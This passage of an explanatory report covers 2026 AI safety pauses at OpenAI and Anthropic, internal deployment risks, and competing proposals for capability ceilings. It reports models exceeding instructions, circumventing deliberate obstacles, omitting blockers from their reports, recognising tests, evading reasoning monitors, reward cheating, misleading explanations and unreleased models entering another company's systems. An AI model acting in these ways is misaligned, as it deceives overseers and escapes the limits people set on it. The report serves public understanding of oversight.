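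GPT-6.1 was in other ways the better product, since it wrote better and was less likely to give up on a hard task. Jain described a trade-off, because an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is also more likely to go round one put there on purpose. Holding the model back meant giving up these improvements, but the loss was limited. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and the company hoped to build future models on the same base, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

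GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most tests of alignment (whether a model does what people intend) and fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, GPT-6.2 more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's programming tool made these omissions much rarer. The model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

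OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 because it exceeded instructions and fell short on honest reporting. GPT-6.2 made more progress on the first fault than on the second. These results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so they don't show how much it improved on GPT-6.1. Jain's explanation did not include a score that GPT-6.1 had missed, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held both models to the same standard. In a report carried by KBC, the computer scientist Tony Cohn welcomed the September decision but told the BBC that independent regulators should check such judgements.

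### Anthropic's steps of 30 November

In August Anthropic had seen no need to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with a 186-page Anthropic report, which argued that the company's safeguards made a pause unnecessary. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three measures in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

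1. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Customers kept the ones they already had.
2. It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety work was not far enough along by then.
3. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use that model to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security could go ahead.

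Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. It was also setting up isolated computers for its most sensitive models, to make their weights harder to steal.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. At that pace, a six-week halt would give up as much progress as a twelve-week halt would have in 2025. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's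 smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay.

The 14-day wait slows research much less, because Anthropic can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster. Fourteen days of work with the old model then produce as much as 11.7 days with the new one, so Anthropic loses little more than two days. Even if the new model doubled the speed, the loss would be seven days. The wait is more useful for examining a model before it can influence its successor. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors, who want new models quickly.

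That pressure is hard to see in the share price. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A critic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) suspected that the company had missed its training schedule and presented the delay as restraint. The essay alone can't rule that out. But moving more than 100 people away from making models more capable would be an expensive way to disguise a late project, and evaluators with access like METR's could check whether it happened.

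### Harm before release

In a staged release, the developer decides at each stage whether to give a new group of people access to the model. One objection is that these decisions come too late, because a model in internal use may already write the developer's code, run experiments and have permissions that no customer would get. In the summer of 2026, unreleased models that OpenAI was testing internally entered another company's systems, which no release decision could have prevented.

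In its August statement, OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. In its September account of Astra, it treated unauthorised actions by the model as a danger both inside and outside the company.

On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen people, reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the report's two main worries: reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat to earn rewards, and the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations to satisfy the people who monitor them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted the companies to stop training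 new ones.

Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The report is poor evidence of how many staff agree, because the employees were anonymous and worried people are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. It is better evidence of what worries them, because neither company's reported reply disputed the concern and OpenAI's own tests had found Astra harder to monitor.

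Anthropic's reply is right about misaligned action but applies less to misuse. Criminals can't use a model that is kept inside the company unless they steal it or have an accomplice there. Keeping a model internal therefore removes most of the risk of misuse by outsiders but does little to reduce the risk of misaligned action.

The remedy is to start the stages earlier. A developer can decide separately whether to begin a training run, whether to let the model use tools on an isolated network, whether to give it to a few staff or all of them, and whether to let it work on its successor. Both companies have begun to do this. Since Astra, OpenAI has required a model to pass an alignment test before its own staff may use it. UNN reports that Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Anthropic's delay to pretraining also adds a check before the model exists.

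These earlier checkpoints need outside evaluators more than release does, because the only people who see a faulty internal model work for the company that wants to finish it. After release, customers eventually complain in public about a faulty product.

### What a withheld model gives its maker

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it. According to Daily Sabah, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of a Claude model that the company had not released. OpenAI used an unreleased model to help prove hundreds of other results. Published proofs are available to everyone, but the companies could also use these models to design products, find flaws in rivals' software or speed up AI research, and keep those results to themselves.

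OpenAI's leaders have warned about this kind of concentration for years. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that a future with broadly distributed power would be safer. In a later statement on the future of AI, it argued that no single company or small group of companies should control the economy. It added that a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would also have the wrong balance of power. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that Altman expressed the same fear of concentration in August.

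Releasing a dangerous model to everyone spreads both its benefits and the means of attack, while using it only internally keeps both with the maker. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise the companies are considering, in which they would offer advanced systems only for particular business, scientific and mathematical uses. More people would benefit than under internal use, but each company would choose who they were, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

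How much power a company gains from a withheld model depends on how far ahead the model is and how the company uses it. If rivals catch up within months, the advantage is temporary, unless the company uses those months to build an even better model. Amodei's waiting period therefore matters for the concentration of power as well as for safety. A company that stops selling its best model but keeps using it to build the next one widens its lead, though more slowly if it also limits that internal use. Telling governments and competitors what the withheld model can do would also help, since they can't prepare for a model they don't know about.

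### A power to block, or an agreed ceiling

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. All three men accept that developers should not pass certain levels of ability without better safeguards. The two texts differ mainly over who would enforce this.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
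| What is limited | Models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security | How far AI may exceed human ability, with limits that can rise over time |
| How to measure it | Mandatory tests by government agencies or testers they license | Perplexity, alongside other tests |
| Who decides | A government agency | Developers, through shared standards |
| What happens to a company that refuses | The agency can block release, training or internal use | The proposal doesn't specify |

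Amodei's plan would also place independent evaluators inside companies, with access similar to employees', much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, which would address the objection that waiting until release to assess a model is too late. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

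The American government can already stop a model in practice, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June. A law with published thresholds and a set procedure could make these decisions more predictable and would give companies a way to contest them.

OpenAI's measure needs some explanation. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each piece that actually comes next. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole passage, and the perplexity is:

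(1 ÷ probability of the passage)^(1 ÷ number of pieces)

A lower perplexity means better prediction. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a "model IQ" and has decided to publish its own figures. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for shared measures on 22 November, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. Suppose two models both give a sentence a probability of 1 in 256. If one divides the sentence into four pieces and the other into eight, their perplexities are 4 and 2, though they predict the sentence equally well.

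256^(1/4) = 4  
256^(1/8) = 2

A common text and a common unit, such as the letter, would solve that problem. The connection between perplexity and exceeding people is less clear. Language models already guess the next word better than people do, and that reveals little about whether they could outwit anyone. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate. He objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's skills without improving its perplexity. Since reinforcement learning is also what worried the employees in the Axios report, a ceiling on perplexity alone could make models more dangerous.

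OpenAI's proposal is stronger on the burden of proof. It would require a developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. If nobody knew whether a model was safe, the developer would have to wait, whereas a law that made the government prove danger would let the developer proceed. Amodei's essay is closer to OpenAI's position here, because its proposal would let an agency block a model that lacks safeguards even if no disaster is imminent.

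Anthropic has lobbied for weaker rules than the essay proposes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that the company had promoted only one federal bill, an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophe. He said Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic has since promised to revise the draft, and its best response to Bullock would be to support a bill that matches the essay.

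Others think even the essay's plan would fail. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so a system that approves models one at a time would approve risky ones. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that tests and reports would restrain a company determined to game them. He adds that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

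### China and the race

Opponents of a slowdown dispute the danger. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's advanced AI, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised President Trump on AI, thought caution was warranted but said that companies should manage the risks themselves and that the warnings were "becoming a panic". Trump called the worry a "hoax" in September, though Anthropic and other companies have since signed an agreement with him to police their own models, as Scripps News reported.

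Huang sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down, just as Amodei and Altman would benefit from rules that suited them. The case for withholding GPT-6.1 rested on test results for a model that went beyond its instructions, not on forecasts of extinction, which it is reasonable to doubt. Those results would be a reason to wait even if every larger fear proved unfounded.

The argument about China is more serious. Hot Air objects that Amodei's law would bind only American companies while Chinese ones published new models nearly every month. Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Raschka's measure of general ability put the best open Chinese model only about three months behind in December, and the same delay would use up nearly half of that lead. A country could delay once or twice and stay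 ahead, but if it delayed every model, it would lose its lead unless its rivals slowed down too. Amodei supports tighter controls on chip exports to slow China down.

China's government has shown little interest in joining. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". But China's safety framework also warns that AI may speed up its own development, so both governments have a reason to talk. Neither has agreed to a slowdown.

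Not all American rivals have slowed down either. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay. Yet Google kept releasing models. In an interview published the day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. Customers who want a newer model than Anthropic will sell can buy one from Google. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

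### Incumbents and the antitrust suit

Rules that apply to every company keep a cautious one from losing ground to its competitors, but the companies proposing them are already in the lead. Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to protect itself from competitors. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than new ones. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, also want federal law to protect start-ups. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that funds start-ups.

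How far the charge of capture holds would depend on the details of the law. Hot Air complains that a draft Anthropic circulated in Congress covered models trained with 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. That threshold alone could cover many smaller developers. But under the framework Anthropic published in June, a developer would be covered only if it also had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A law that kept this second condition would exempt nearly all start-ups. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the charge, because capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas AI companies are arguing for regulation in public.

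If Congress doesn't act, the companies could agree on limits among themselves. American competition law lets a company slow down by itself, but an agreement among competitors to hold back products can be illegal even if their motives are good, because it leaves customers with less choice. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement, the Associated Press reported.

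Public statements are weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract or a secret meeting, since rivals can reach the same opinion independently. Anthropic's delay of its own training therefore carries fairly little antitrust risk. OpenAI's plan for shared limits carries more, because it would work only if competitors committed to the same ceiling. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. By then lawyers were already advising laboratories on the problem, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

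A limit set by law largely avoids this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law have not made a private agreement. It would also bind companies that don't want to slow down, which a voluntary standard can't do.
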